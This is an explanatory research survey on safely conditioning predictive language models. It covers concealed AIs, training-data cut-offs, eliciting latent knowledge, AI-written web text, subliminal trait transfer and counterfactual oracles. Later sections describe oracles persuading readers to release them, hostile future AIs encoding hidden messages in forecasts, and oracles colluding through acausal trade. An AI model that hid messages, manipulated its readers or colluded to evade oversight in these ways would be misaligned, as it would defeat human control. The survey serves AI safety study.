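Instead of excluding AI, the user could try to make sure that any AI in the predicted world is harmless. The prompt might describe a world where all the major laboratories have settled on a method that the user considers relatively safe. Hubinger and colleagues mention whole brain emulation, which runs a copy of a person's brain on a computer, and imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of that model.

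A prompt can add things the real world may lack, such as better coordination between laboratories and more thorough testing. This is one reply to the objection that anybody who knows a safe method should just use it. The reports could also announce that a technique works while describing it only vaguely. This makes a predictor that is unsure about the technique expect success more, but a predictor that is certain the technique fails will treat the announcement as evidence that people are mistaken or that something is manipulating them.

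The paper argues that this probably can't be the main defence, because nobody yet knows well enough how to align powerful agents, and that it would be more useful as a backstop to a condition meant to exclude AI altogether. It might be particularly helpful when the predictor expects a chain of predictors, each predicting the next, with an agent at the end, because the user would then have some influence over how people built that agent.

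Adding the backstop to the prompt can also raise the concealed AI's share. In the example, where the disaster has probability 0.001, an agreement that would follow it in one world out of twenty raises that share from 9% to 67%. If the agreement would follow half the time, the share rises only to 17%, so a backstop should be something to which the predictor already assigns a probability of about one half. The agreement also binds only later developers, so it doesn't affect how a concealed AI was built years earlier.

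Even harmless AIs would cause another problem if some of them are predictors whose output people act on. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a fall in the stock market. People read the prediction and sell, and the market falls. A predictor that accounts for this effect has several forecasts that would each come true if made, and it may give the one that makes the world easiest to predict. A prompt could try to avoid this by describing a world where nobody reads the predictions, but people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the description would again suggest that something strange is happening out of sight.

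The paper considers a cleverer prompt, in which people agree to ignore the predictor's output if a true random number generator gives a certain result. No AI could influence a truly random number, but the prompt can only include a report of the number, and a hidden AI might have tampered with the generator or the report. Other predictors in that world could also anticipate this predictor's output. The paper concludes that the prompt probably has to exclude all powerful AIs, not only malign ones.

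### Moving the date back

The floor, $ms$, limits all the conditions so far, and an earlier date is the only condition in the table that lowers it. A predictor should give a far smaller chance to a hidden superintelligence in 1990 than to one today. If that chance falls from 0.0001 to one in a billion, the probability that an AI caused the disaster of probability 0.00001 falls from 91% to 0.01%. Impressive work is also more likely to be human if it has an earlier date. Hubinger and colleagues compare an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990, which top human players must have played, with one in 2022, which almost certainly came from a machine.

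The most thorough way to do this is to train the predictor only on text from before some date and then ask about the years up to the present. The predictor has no data from those years, so the user can describe a different version of them without contradicting anything it was trained on. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests using hindsight to choose that version. If people have since found that a neglected research plan would have worked, they could prompt the predictor with a world where researchers chose that plan, preferably when the real choice depended on a small accident.

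Researchers now build date-limited models, though to study history and test financial forecasts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) trained only on text from before 1931. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the ChronoGPT family has a separate version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text that had appeared by its date. These later cut-offs are closer to what the safety proposal needs, because researchers who have never seen a computer cannot do much alignment research.

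Restricting the training data to earlier text produces a weaker model. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 and trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on more than two passes through them. It answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, while a smaller modern model, Qwen3-4B, got 77%. Luo and colleagues warn that part of this gap may come from the unfamiliar language and subject matter of modern tests. Yearly models with recent cut-offs avoid that problem, but the largest in the families they survey has 4 billion parameters, far too few for years of original research. Hubinger and colleagues propose assembling very large datasets now, so that people can still train competitive models when later text has become too risky to use.

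A strict cut-off is also hard to enforce. Luo and colleagues measured their model's surprise at 2,344 historical events and found that it grew for events after 1913, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat, so the date limit had a real effect. But scanned books carry library stamps, catalogue numbers and notes added much later. An older model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the words "Digitized by Google", and the model with the 1930 cut-off correctly names the American president of 1936. The name might be a lucky guess, but the notice must come from the scanning of the books in the internet age. A capable predictor could work out from such traces that its text was collected long after it was written, and it would then be somewhat less confident that no advanced AI was around to tamper with the text.

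Modern material can re-enter when developers teach the model to follow instructions. Luo and colleagues took every answer in their training examples from documents written before 1913 and allowed almost no words that weren't in the source passage. But Claude Opus, a present-day AI, wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked for later knowledge.

Putting an old date on a modern model's prompt would be far cheaper, but the predictor has to allow for the possibility that the date is fake. Early tests with a GPT-3.5 model suggest that models may treat dates erratically. When Hubinger and colleagues asked it whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected those dated after 2022. It sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted the same article dated 2100, and it did not flag snow in New York in July as suspicious. Hubinger and colleagues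 suggest marking every training document with its true date and web address, so that the predictor has reason to trust these marks.

More recent work supports the worry that a date in the prompt is not enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cut-off does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model trained on old Chinese texts, cites Underwood and colleagues' argument that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronism.

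If a prompt contradicts known history, the model may not interpret it as the user intends. Hubinger and colleagues consider giving reports of a nuclear war in 2020 to a model whose training data runs to 2022. That data includes two years of news in which there was no war. The model might treat the reports as a request to imagine a different past, which is what the user wants. It might also treat them as fiction, or as evidence that superintelligences manipulated the past. Jermyn's prompt about a ban on machine learning has the same problem from its first line, because it begins in the year 2000.

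If a model handled such prompts as intended, the benefits would be large, because the user could remove AI from the past at a point where it was easy to remove and let the predicted researchers work for a very long time. Lucassen and Hubinger leave open how far back to go, because each step back makes a concealed AI less likely but the predictions less accurate.

### When the predictor counts its own existence as evidence

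A predictor may still have access to the present-day fact that somebody built it, however carefully its developers cut off the training data. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model could also take into account its size, its design and the amount of text it was trained on. If it uses these as evidence about the world in the prompt, it will assign more probability to histories that lead to a model like itself.

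This would work directly against a condition of "no AI". For example, a prompt might report a disaster in 2015 that stopped AI research. From the reports alone, the predictor assigns 99% probability to lasting damage and 1% to a false report or a quick recovery. It then weights each history by how likely that history was to produce a predictor like itself by now. If that likelihood is 0.001 after lasting damage and 0.5 otherwise, the weights become 0.00099 and 0.005, and the probability of a false report or a quick recovery rises from 1% to about 83%. The better a condition is at preventing AI, the more this update lowers the probability that the condition held.

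The idea of a camera gives another reason to expect an effect like this. The user wants pages from a world where hardly anyone can train a large model, but a predictor predicts pages that got into a training set, which requires somebody to be collecting text to train one. Just after a nuclear war, people might write excellent research that no scraper ever collects.

A user could try to avoid the problem by asking only about the period between the last training data and the model's completion. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Developers in a different history might finish sooner, and the model may lack information about how long it took to build, so it could still predict a world that already contains it. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be tolerable, since a self-fulfilling prophecy made for that world need not come true in ours, but it would be dangerous if the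 model could find prophecies that fulfil themselves in many different worlds.

It is hard to tell from a real predictor's training whether it would reason like this. Every training document comes from a history in which its developers built it. A predictor that always assumes its own existence and one that never takes it into account could do equally well on all of these documents. Their predictions would differ only when a user describes a world without AI.

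### Setting the fact instead of showing a report

If the user could set "no concealed AI exists" as a fact, instead of only showing the predictor reports of it, both $m$ and the floor would be zero. Lucassen and Hubinger ask whether somebody could train a predictor with an "omniscient narrator" whose statements it takes as true, and how much more useful that predictor would be.

The closest research problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has worked out about the world but does not show in its predictions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of a diamond in a vault. They assume for the sake of argument that the predictor infers hidden states with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each depends on certain others. If the predictor expects a diamond on the screen because a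 robber will tamper with the camera, some of its variables must represent the tampering.

To read those variables, the developers add a second output to the model, called the reporter, which answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer, and hope it will stay honest about scenes that people cannot judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own variables into the terms people use, and so reports the tampering. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, and so reports that the diamond is safe.

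The honest model and the human simulator give the same answers on every scene where people know the truth, so training can't favor the honest one. If the labelers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

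A perfectly concealed AI is about the worst case for such a reporter. Developers could train it on journal pages whose authors they know, then ask whether an AI wrote the missing article. A human simulator would answer no, because no human reader could tell. The omniscient narrator has a similar problem. People can only train it with statements they believe, so "there is no AI" might come to mean "everybody believes there is no AI", which is also true in a world with a concealed AI.

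An honest reporter would also do less than the narrator. The predictor's model may leave it uncertain whether there is a concealed AI, in which case the reporter would give a probability, such as 9%. This would be very valuable, since the user could see when a condition had become too improbable and choose a milder one. But it would not make the remaining articles human-written. For that, the user would have to change the predictor's calculation to remove the worlds that contain the AI.

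In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that a year's work would bring either significant progress towards a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Work from 2026 still describes the problem as open, although there is now better evidence that models contain information that their outputs leave out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) collects findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that simple readouts of a model's internal activations recover information about truth without labels for those activations. It proposes training a model under many different qualities of oversight so that, once deployed, the model can use what it has learned about an ideal evaluator.

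*MechELK* (2026) lists weaknesses of one such readout method, which compares a model's activations on contrasting statements. The method needs carefully built pairs of statements, does worse on multi-step reasoning, and cannot distinguish knowledge a model has but isn't expressing from knowledge it lacks. The paper is not the most reliable guide to the field, since it credits the problem to the wrong researchers. But the last weakness would matter a great deal here, because a reading of "no concealed AI" could mean either that the predictor has ruled one out or that it never represented the question.

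The most direct test is *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. Tools for examining the model's internals consistently helped, but the best technique in every setting was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue.

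This result is encouraging for finding secrets that developers planted and can check. It falls short of showing that we could tell whether a predicted world contains an AI that no person in it could detect. The winning technique also works by showing the model more text, so for a predictor it is another observation conditional. If a predictor's reply begins "The real author of this article was", the predictor will name whoever such a sentence would most likely name, which is still one of the researchers in a world with a well-hidden AI.

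## AI-written text that passes as human in the training data

Even an AI that is neither powerful nor especially well hidden can make an article's byline misleading. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have published a great deal of text that a language model wrote or reworked, often under their own names. Recent training data therefore includes many documents that their stated author did not write, or did not write alone. A predictor that has learned this should give some probability to an AI author even when nothing in the prompt is unusual. Researchers can estimate how common such text is, although nobody can measure the prior odds of a hidden superintelligence.

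### How much published text comes from AI

Three recent studies estimate how much of the web is AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training data. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* uses English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only newly published English pages, sampled from the Internet Archive.

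*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) checked articles from 1,528 newspapers. All four studies used versions of Pangram, a classifier trained to tell AI text from human text. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) counted words instead.

| Source | Sample | Share written or edited by AI | Method | Known errors |
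|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million web pages, 2019 to August 2026 | 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus a second detector for English, corrected for errors | Open Pangram wrongly flags 4.5% of English-only pages and misses 28% of fully AI-written English text |
| Pew Research Center | 490,000 English web pages, 2021 to July 2026 | 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT | Open Pangram, uncorrected | Flags about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT |
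| Dolezal and colleagues | New English web pages, August 2022 to May 2025 | About 35% by mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | None on texts over 50 words, in the authors' own small tests |
| Russell and colleagues | 186,507 newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9.1% | Pangram v2 | False alarms on 0.001% of news texts (developer's figure) or 0.08% (outside study) |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | 1.19 million biomedical papers, 2017 to 2025 | 77% in 2025, 89% in December 2025 | Word frequencies | Within two percentage points in simulations |

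The web figures agree less well than the two 35% results suggest. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) gives Pew's figure of 10% for all English pages, old and new, in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' figure for English-only pages a month later is more than three times as high, although both teams used the same archive and open detector.

Pew reports the share of pages the detector flagged, without adjusting for those it missed. If the detector missed 28% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, the adjusted figure would still be only about 13%. The rest of the difference between the teams' estimates presumably comes from other choices, such as where each team set the threshold for a flag, or Visokay and colleagues' decision to leave out pages with less than 500 characters of main text. The share of English web pages written by AI is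 uncertain by a factor of two or more.

In science, the estimates depend even more on what counts as AI involvement. Holzwarth and colleagues track 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became more common after ChatGPT. For example, if the trend from 2018 to 2022 had continued, 33% of abstracts would have contained "these" in December 2025, but 50% did. Even if every abstract written with AI help contained the word, at least $(0.50-0.33)/(1-0.33)$, or about 25%, must have had such help. Combining many such words gives a much tighter estimate. The method assumes that people's own vocabulary kept to its old trend, but the authors acknowledge that people may have started to copy the style of language models.

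The 89% also includes any paper with traces of AI anywhere in it. Among random 255-word passages from December 2025, the share with such traces was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. For all of 2025, the share was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest, so much of this is probably help with English. Other studies give lower estimates. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) classifies 18.8% of that field's 2025 abstracts as influenced by language models, with a false-alarm rate below 1% on abstracts from before 2023. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimates a share of around 10% for all papers published in 2024.

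None of these methods can reliably tell whether an AI polished a researcher's sentences or chose the claims in them, a difference that matters a lot for a predictor. Detectors also disagree about individual texts. When Russell and colleagues ran a second commercial detector on 1,000 news articles, it agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels. Several of the study's authors work for the company that makes Pangram.

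A person's name on an article is weak evidence that no AI wrote it. Russell and colleagues read 200 of the flagged newspaper articles and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. If a predictor starts with their 9.1% as the probability that an article involved AI, a reporter's name and the lack of a disclosure lower that probability only to 8.8%, because about 96% of AI-assisted articles also have a name and no disclosure.

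### Training on data without AI text

If AI text in the training data makes a predictor expect AI authors, developers could try to remove it. Hubinger and colleagues consider this among their possible remedies. It resembles training only on text from before some date, but developers could keep newer documents that they knew people had written. The training data would then include a great deal about AI but no AI output, and the model might learn that its camera never records such output. It would then predict a human author when asked to continue a journal article, even in a world full of AIs.

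Hubinger and colleagues see three problems with this. One is that the filter has to be almost perfect. Let $b$ be the share of AI text before filtering, $d$ the share of AI text that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of human text that it wrongly removes. The share of AI text in what remains is

$$\frac{b(1-d)}{b(1-d)+(1-b)(1-f)}$$

With Visokay and colleagues' figures for English-only pages, $b$ is 0.328, $d$ is 0.72 and $f$ is 0.045. Out of 1,000 pages, 328 involve AI. The filter misses 92 of them and keeps 642 of the 672 human pages, so about 12.5% of the remaining pages still involve AI. With the adjusted Pew figure of 13% for $b$ and Pew's lower false-alarm rate, the share would be about 4%.

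These results rest on the assumption that AI-edited pages are as hard to detect as fully AI-written ones. Visokay and colleagues found that the open detector's success rate on English text ranged from 66% to 100% across the collections on which they could fairly test it. The 72% figure comes from a collection written largely by models from around 2023.

A better detector helps, but it still leaves too much AI text in the data. Visokay and colleagues also tried Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on the same collection. It missed 36% of the AI texts that the open model had missed and 4% of those the open model had caught, or about 13% overall. It flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. After filtering with Pangram 4, about 6% of the remaining English pages would still involve AI. To reduce that to one page in 10,000, a detector could miss only about two in 10,000 AI pages.

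A few leaks matter because of how training works. Suppose that a share $q$ of the filtered documents comes from AIs, and the model gives AI authors a probability of $\varepsilon$. If it can otherwise tell the two kinds of text apart, its average loss from getting the author wrong is

$$-q\ln\varepsilon-(1-q)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

This is lowest when $\varepsilon=q$ and infinite when $\varepsilon=0$. Training therefore pushes the model towards the true share of leaked text and away from the rule "never predict an AI". The leaked documents are also the ones that a detector took for human writing, so a model trained on them could learn that AI text gets through and that it looks like human writing when it does.

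Developers could accept only documents with proof of human authorship. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the web may need cryptographic records of who made what, though their concern is public debate rather than training predictors. Requiring such records would shrink the training data considerably, and a person could still sign a text that an AI wrote.

The second problem would remain even if no AI-written text leaked into the training data. Developers choose which documents the model sees but do not directly control the rule it learns from them. They want it to learn "my data contain only what people write", but it might instead learn "my data contain only what this detector lets through", which would fit the data just as well. The two rules lead to different predictions when a user describes a world with a more capable AI whose writing the detector would not recognize.

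The unwanted rule is quite plausible because real filters leave patterns of their own in the data. Visokay and colleagues found that the open detector's false alarms were concentrated on particular websites, as if the page templates had triggered them rather than the writing. Learning quirks like these can help a model predict its data.

Hubinger and colleagues consider the third problem perhaps the most serious. An AI can get a person to write text that serves the AI's aims. The filter would correctly keep this text in the data, since a person wrote it, and the model could correctly predict a human author. The filtering proposal doesn't help, because it controls whose writing the camera records but not who influenced the writer.

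A mild form of this influence may already exist. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people have begun to use in speech the words that language models use unusually often. This change in style could have happened without anyone intending it. An AI that persuaded a researcher to publish a false theorem would be acting far more deliberately.

### Traits that survive filtering

AI text that looks harmless might still carry something harmful. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts the basic experiment. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on these sequences, which never mention cats. Asked about animals, the student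 sometimes answers with lines such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Researchers guard against simpler explanations in two ways. They filter out explicit and subtle references to the trait before training, as described in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They also train a second student on data from a model without the trait, to check that number sequences alone do not cause the change. The tests cover a tendency towards misalignment as well as favourite animals, and use code and written-out reasoning as well as numbers. Numbers gave the strongest effect in the original work, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026).

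*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often also become more likely to show related traits, so testing a student only for the teacher's trait could miss some of what it picked up.

How far this applies to a predictor depends on how developers train it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models when they trained students through OpenAI's service, and they also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The results on OpenAI's models are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

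Those details matter because later studies trace much of the effect to the training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by restricting how much a model's weights can change. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that the transfer was typically absent when fine-tuning could change all the weights freely, but could be strong under LoRA or with an explicit penalty on large changes. The paper suggests that these restrictions push a model towards simple changes, and that taking on the teacher's trait may be one of these. Adding more training data also strengthened the effect.

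A predictor trained from scratch on web text adjusts all its weights and shares no starting model with the AIs that wrote some of that text. The standard number experiments are therefore weak evidence that it would absorb hidden traits. They are much stronger evidence of a risk when a developer fine-tunes a model on filtered output from a related model, particularly with LoRA.

Some transfer also happens between unrelated models. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which a simple dataset of concise answers carried a bias from one family of models to another. None of the defences they tried reliably detected the bias in the data. In other follow-up work, a bias survived faithful paraphrasing and was even transmitted by text that openly contradicted it. This transfer seems to depend partly on meaning, for example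 on which words a teacher prefers, so it is less mysterious than the transfer in the number experiments. It is also closer to what would happen with a predictor trained on web text.

Efforts to find or block the signal have had partial success. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes methods for identifying the part of a dataset that carries a trait, but existing methods require knowing which trait to look for. Another method combines several datasets so that a trait present in only a few of them does not show in the output, though the model can still learn it. Follow-up studies found that adding one fixed vector to a model's internal activations nearly reproduces the change in its preferences, which may make the change easier to find once somebody suspects it.

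These results are a problem for filters that check content, since a document can pass every check and still carry a trait of the model that wrote it. But the experiments measure the student model's preferences. They don't show whether the student also learns that an AI wrote its data, which is what would change a predictor's guess about an author.

### Whether a model notices an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues give an example that is now mainly of historical interest. They prompted a GPT-3.5 model with the heading "The future of AI" and always chose the most probable next token. The model produced a bland article about automation and jobs that ended with the sentence "This article was written by an AI writer." They took this to mean that by the end, the model had put most of its probability on an AI author.

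They also list reasons for caution. The model's further training after it learned to predict text may have taught it to call itself an AI. When they put the line about the author at the top of the article, the model completed it with "[Sophia]". Its own prose may have changed the model's prediction, or it may have learned that a line like this at the end of an article usually belongs to an AI. The same prompt also gave a different output when they tried it again later.

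AI detectors provide better evidence that a language model could recognize such text, because some of the best detectors are language models. Open Pangram is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model with about 3 billion parameters. Binoculars, the second detector that Visokay and colleagues used, needs no training on labelled examples. It measures how unlikely a text is under one existing language model and compares that with how unlikely a second model's predictions are under the first. On one large English collection, it detected 73% of fully AI-written texts. The probabilities that a predictor already computes therefore contain much of the information needed to identify an AI author, but this does not show that an ordinary model uses that information when it predicts what comes next.

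If a model detects signs of AI authorship in its own output, a prompt written entirely by people may not be enough to keep the predicted author human. After a few pages, most of the text the model sees is its own. Suppose it starts with a 5% probability that the author is an AI, and each paragraph it adds multiplies the odds of an AI author by 1.5. After ten paragraphs, the probability of an AI author is about 75%.

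This drift should not happen if the model writes exactly as it expects the author to write, because its samples would then be no more AI-like, on average, than it had already allowed for. The problem arises only if the model is better at recognizing imitations than at producing them. Hubinger and colleagues think this is likely, because many things are easier to check than to create. For example, it is extremely hard to find two large primes from their product, but easy to check them by multiplying. They expect developers to deal anyway with the simplest version of the problem, in which a model treats its own past output as what it should predict, because such a model would be useless for almost any purpose.

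### From AI text to a concealed AI

People already publish text that seems meant for language models. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites that republish propaganda in many languages and attract few human readers. Researchers who examined it in 2025 suspected that the operators wanted web crawlers to collect the articles and chatbots to repeat them. They inferred this motive from how the sites work, but the case still makes it reasonable for a predictor to assign some probability to someone having placed a document in its data on purpose.

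There is good evidence that AI text often appears under human names and that some of it would get through a filter. There is also evidence that some people write with models in mind. But the people behind the Pravda network are ordinary political actors, and the studies of AI text measure the use of commercial tools. None of this work is evidence that a powerful AI exists unnoticed, or that one has chosen text to influence a predictor's users. So the 32.8% figure for English pages is not an estimate of $m$, the predictor's prior odds of a concealed AI.

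Ordinary AI tools can even make a concealed AI a less likely explanation for impressive work. A researcher using a well-known AI system is one natural way an article can be produced, so this possibility adds to $x$, the condition's natural probability. When $ms$ is 0.001 and unaided people would produce a result with probability 0.00001, the posterior probability of a concealed AI is 99%. If people with ordinary AI tools would produce it with probability 0.001, the posterior falls to 50%. The user would still often be reading a prediction of an AI's work, but half the time people in that world would know they were using that AI.

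## Later AIs: planted text and simulations

Even if a prompt describes a world without AI, one can still arise later in that world. That AI could plant text for a predictor to show to earlier readers, or it could simulate the predictor's data and change what comes next.

Specifying a world without AI in the prompt is a fair defence against text planted by a later AI, because it makes that AI less likely to exist. It doesn't help against a simulation, because whoever runs the simulation lives outside the world the prompt describes.

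### Writing for earlier readers

A concealed AI has to stage whatever the prompt reports, but a later AI doesn't. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it only has to publish some alignment work that would manipulate us if a predictor showed it to us now. Its motives would be as strange as the concealed AI's, but it would need little effort, and the prompt doesn't have to be improbable. The risk depends on how likely such an AI is to appear before the article's date and how much it publishes.

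The number of matching articles an AI publishes matters because a predictor estimates where a matching page most likely comes from. Suppose people publish ten articles that fit the user's prompt in every history, and one history in a hundred also produces an AI of this kind, which publishes 1,000. Across a hundred histories, people and the AI have each written 1,000 matching articles. If the histories contain about the same amount of text, the predictor should give the AI a 50% chance of having written the article, although it gave such an AI only a 1% chance of existing. A prompt that asks for the lead article in one issue of one journal limits this effect, because that issue has only one lead article however much the AI publishes.

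### Predicting a world where nobody reads the answer

Research on *oracles*, AIs that only answer questions, dealt with a related problem some years earlier. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has a reason to choose self-fulfilling forecasts. It might also write an answer that persuades its readers to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the *counterfactual oracle* to remove these incentives. After the oracle answers, a random device determines what happens next. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and then read its answer. Occasionally the device triggers an *erasure*, in which nobody ever reads the answer and an automatic system later checks it against what happened and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

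Let $F$ be the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months, let $o$ be the oracle's answer, and let $U$ be the event that the answer goes unread. With a scoring rule such as $-(F-o)^2$, the oracle's expected reward is

$$P(U)\times\mathbb{E}\left[-(F-o)^2\mid U\right]$$

The oracle cannot change $P(U)$, the probability that nobody reads its answer. An unread answer also cannot affect $F$, so the oracle's best answer is $o=\mathbb{E}[F\mid U]$, the expected value of $F$ when nobody sees the forecast. An answer that tricks people into releasing the oracle earns no reward, because people see the answer only after the oracle can no longer be rewarded.

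In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. A published forecast of 10.5 would be self-fulfilling, since 4.2 plus 6.3 is 10.5. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased unread. Its error on those fell to zero, while its published forecasts stayed wrong, as the design intends.

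The drawback is that the oracle can only answer questions that somebody settles after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if people test the treatment when they haven't seen the forecast.

Later versions implement the same idea differently. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents it as two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the second copy. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong takes up a question from Paul Christiano and concludes that a plain sequence predictor can achieve the same result without a reward.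 The predictor receives a special signal whenever its answer goes unread, and it predicts what follows that signal.

For a language model, the equivalent is a prompt containing a report that a random device told people to ignore the model's output. As an earlier section explained, a hidden AI could have faked that report. People in the predicted world might also draw conclusions from the device's instruction. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that they exist only in a prediction, and the device tells people to ignore one answer in a hundred. A user who asks about the case where the answer is ignored makes that instruction certain in the predicted world, so seeing it raises people's estimate there from 1% to about 50%. Hubinger and colleagues worry that people with such strong evidence would change their behaviour. In their example, a company asks a model to predict interviews with Bill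 Gates and follows his advice. The predicted Gates might notice from the questions that his answers are being used to run a company, and nobody knows what he would do then.

### A message from the unread world

The counterfactual oracle removes the influence of its own answer, but it can't control which other agents exist in the world where nobody reads that answer. A forum reader noticed that a future AI could exploit this, and Armstrong later analyzed the problem.

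Suppose an oracle has to forecast a number two days ahead, and a hostile AI will take over after one day if nobody reads the forecast. The AI will then control the number, so it can make the forecast come true and give the oracle a perfect score. In return, the oracle has to include a message in the forecast, perhaps in the last few digits, that would lead people to build the hostile AI sooner if they did read it.

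The oracle expects a reward, so it needs no unusual reasoning for this. But the AI has to be willing to give something up in one world for a benefit in another, as in the counterfactual mugging.

A predictor that seeks no reward is harder to influence with rewards, but it can still pass on the AI's message. If the AI picks a number whose digits encode a message, an accurate forecast of that number contains the message too. A four-digit price can carry only about 13 bits, which is too few to encode every three-letter combination. But a user who wants alignment research asks the predictor for a whole article, and the AI can write that article itself.

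If several oracles are in use and their forecasts overlap in time, a message can travel further back. The hostile AI that the first message creates can use an oracle consulted a day earlier, and each repetition of this step moves the AI's arrival to an earlier date.

Short forecasts reduce this problem, because the AI has to appear, take over and act before the forecast's date. Gaps in forecasting also help, because if no oracle anywhere forecasts past a certain date, no message from after that date can reach the people before it. Users could create such gaps by not consulting any oracle for a week whenever a one-week oracle's answer goes unread. But everyone would have to cooperate, and people would be tempted to cheat because longer forecasts are more useful.

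A more reassuring reply is that a chain of this sort can only hasten a hostile AI that would have arisen anyway. If the unread world never produces one, there is no AI to send the message, so a condition that makes AI unlikely throughout the forecast period works fairly well. It works less well if people come to rely on oracles for their safety research, because losing that help in the unread world makes a hostile AI more likely there than in the world where they have it.

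Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers, each of which people have judged safe to read. With several oracles, answers that are safe separately may still be dangerous together, since two five-bit answers make a ten-bit message. The design also can't output a research article, so it is of little use for the proposal in *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

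### When other people have predictors too

The reassuring reply depends on there being only one oracle, or on a single random device hiding all the oracles' answers together. Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle, and each uses its own random device to hide 1% of its oracle's answers. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, people still read the second oracle's answer 99% of the time, so the first oracle learns almost entirely from a world that another oracle is influencing.

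The fictional companies show how much this matters. Take the one heading for a profit of 6, and assume that both oracles make the same forecast $p$ and that a forecast has the usual effect when people read only one of them. Each oracle's best forecast for the case where its own answer goes unread is then

$$p=0.99\,(0.7\times 6+0.6\,p)+0.01\times 6$$

This gives a $p$ of about 10.4, almost the self-fulfilling value of 10.5, although neither oracle tried to influence anything. Each accurately forecast a world where people read the other's forecast.

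Armstrong and O'Rourke saw part of this problem. They warn that after an erasure, the operators must not ask a second oracle the same question, since the first oracle might predict this and forecast a world where people read the second one's answer. Operators can follow that rule themselves but can't make everyone else follow it.

Oracles that seek a reward could go further by cooperating. Each could put a message in its answer that leads people to build an AI that rewards the other oracle. If people read only one answer, the oracle whose answer went unread gets the reward. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, uses the term *acausal trade* for a deal between agents who cannot interact causally. The two oracles could make such a deal by predicting each other. They could then bring about a hostile AI even if none would have arisen naturally, rather than only hasten one.

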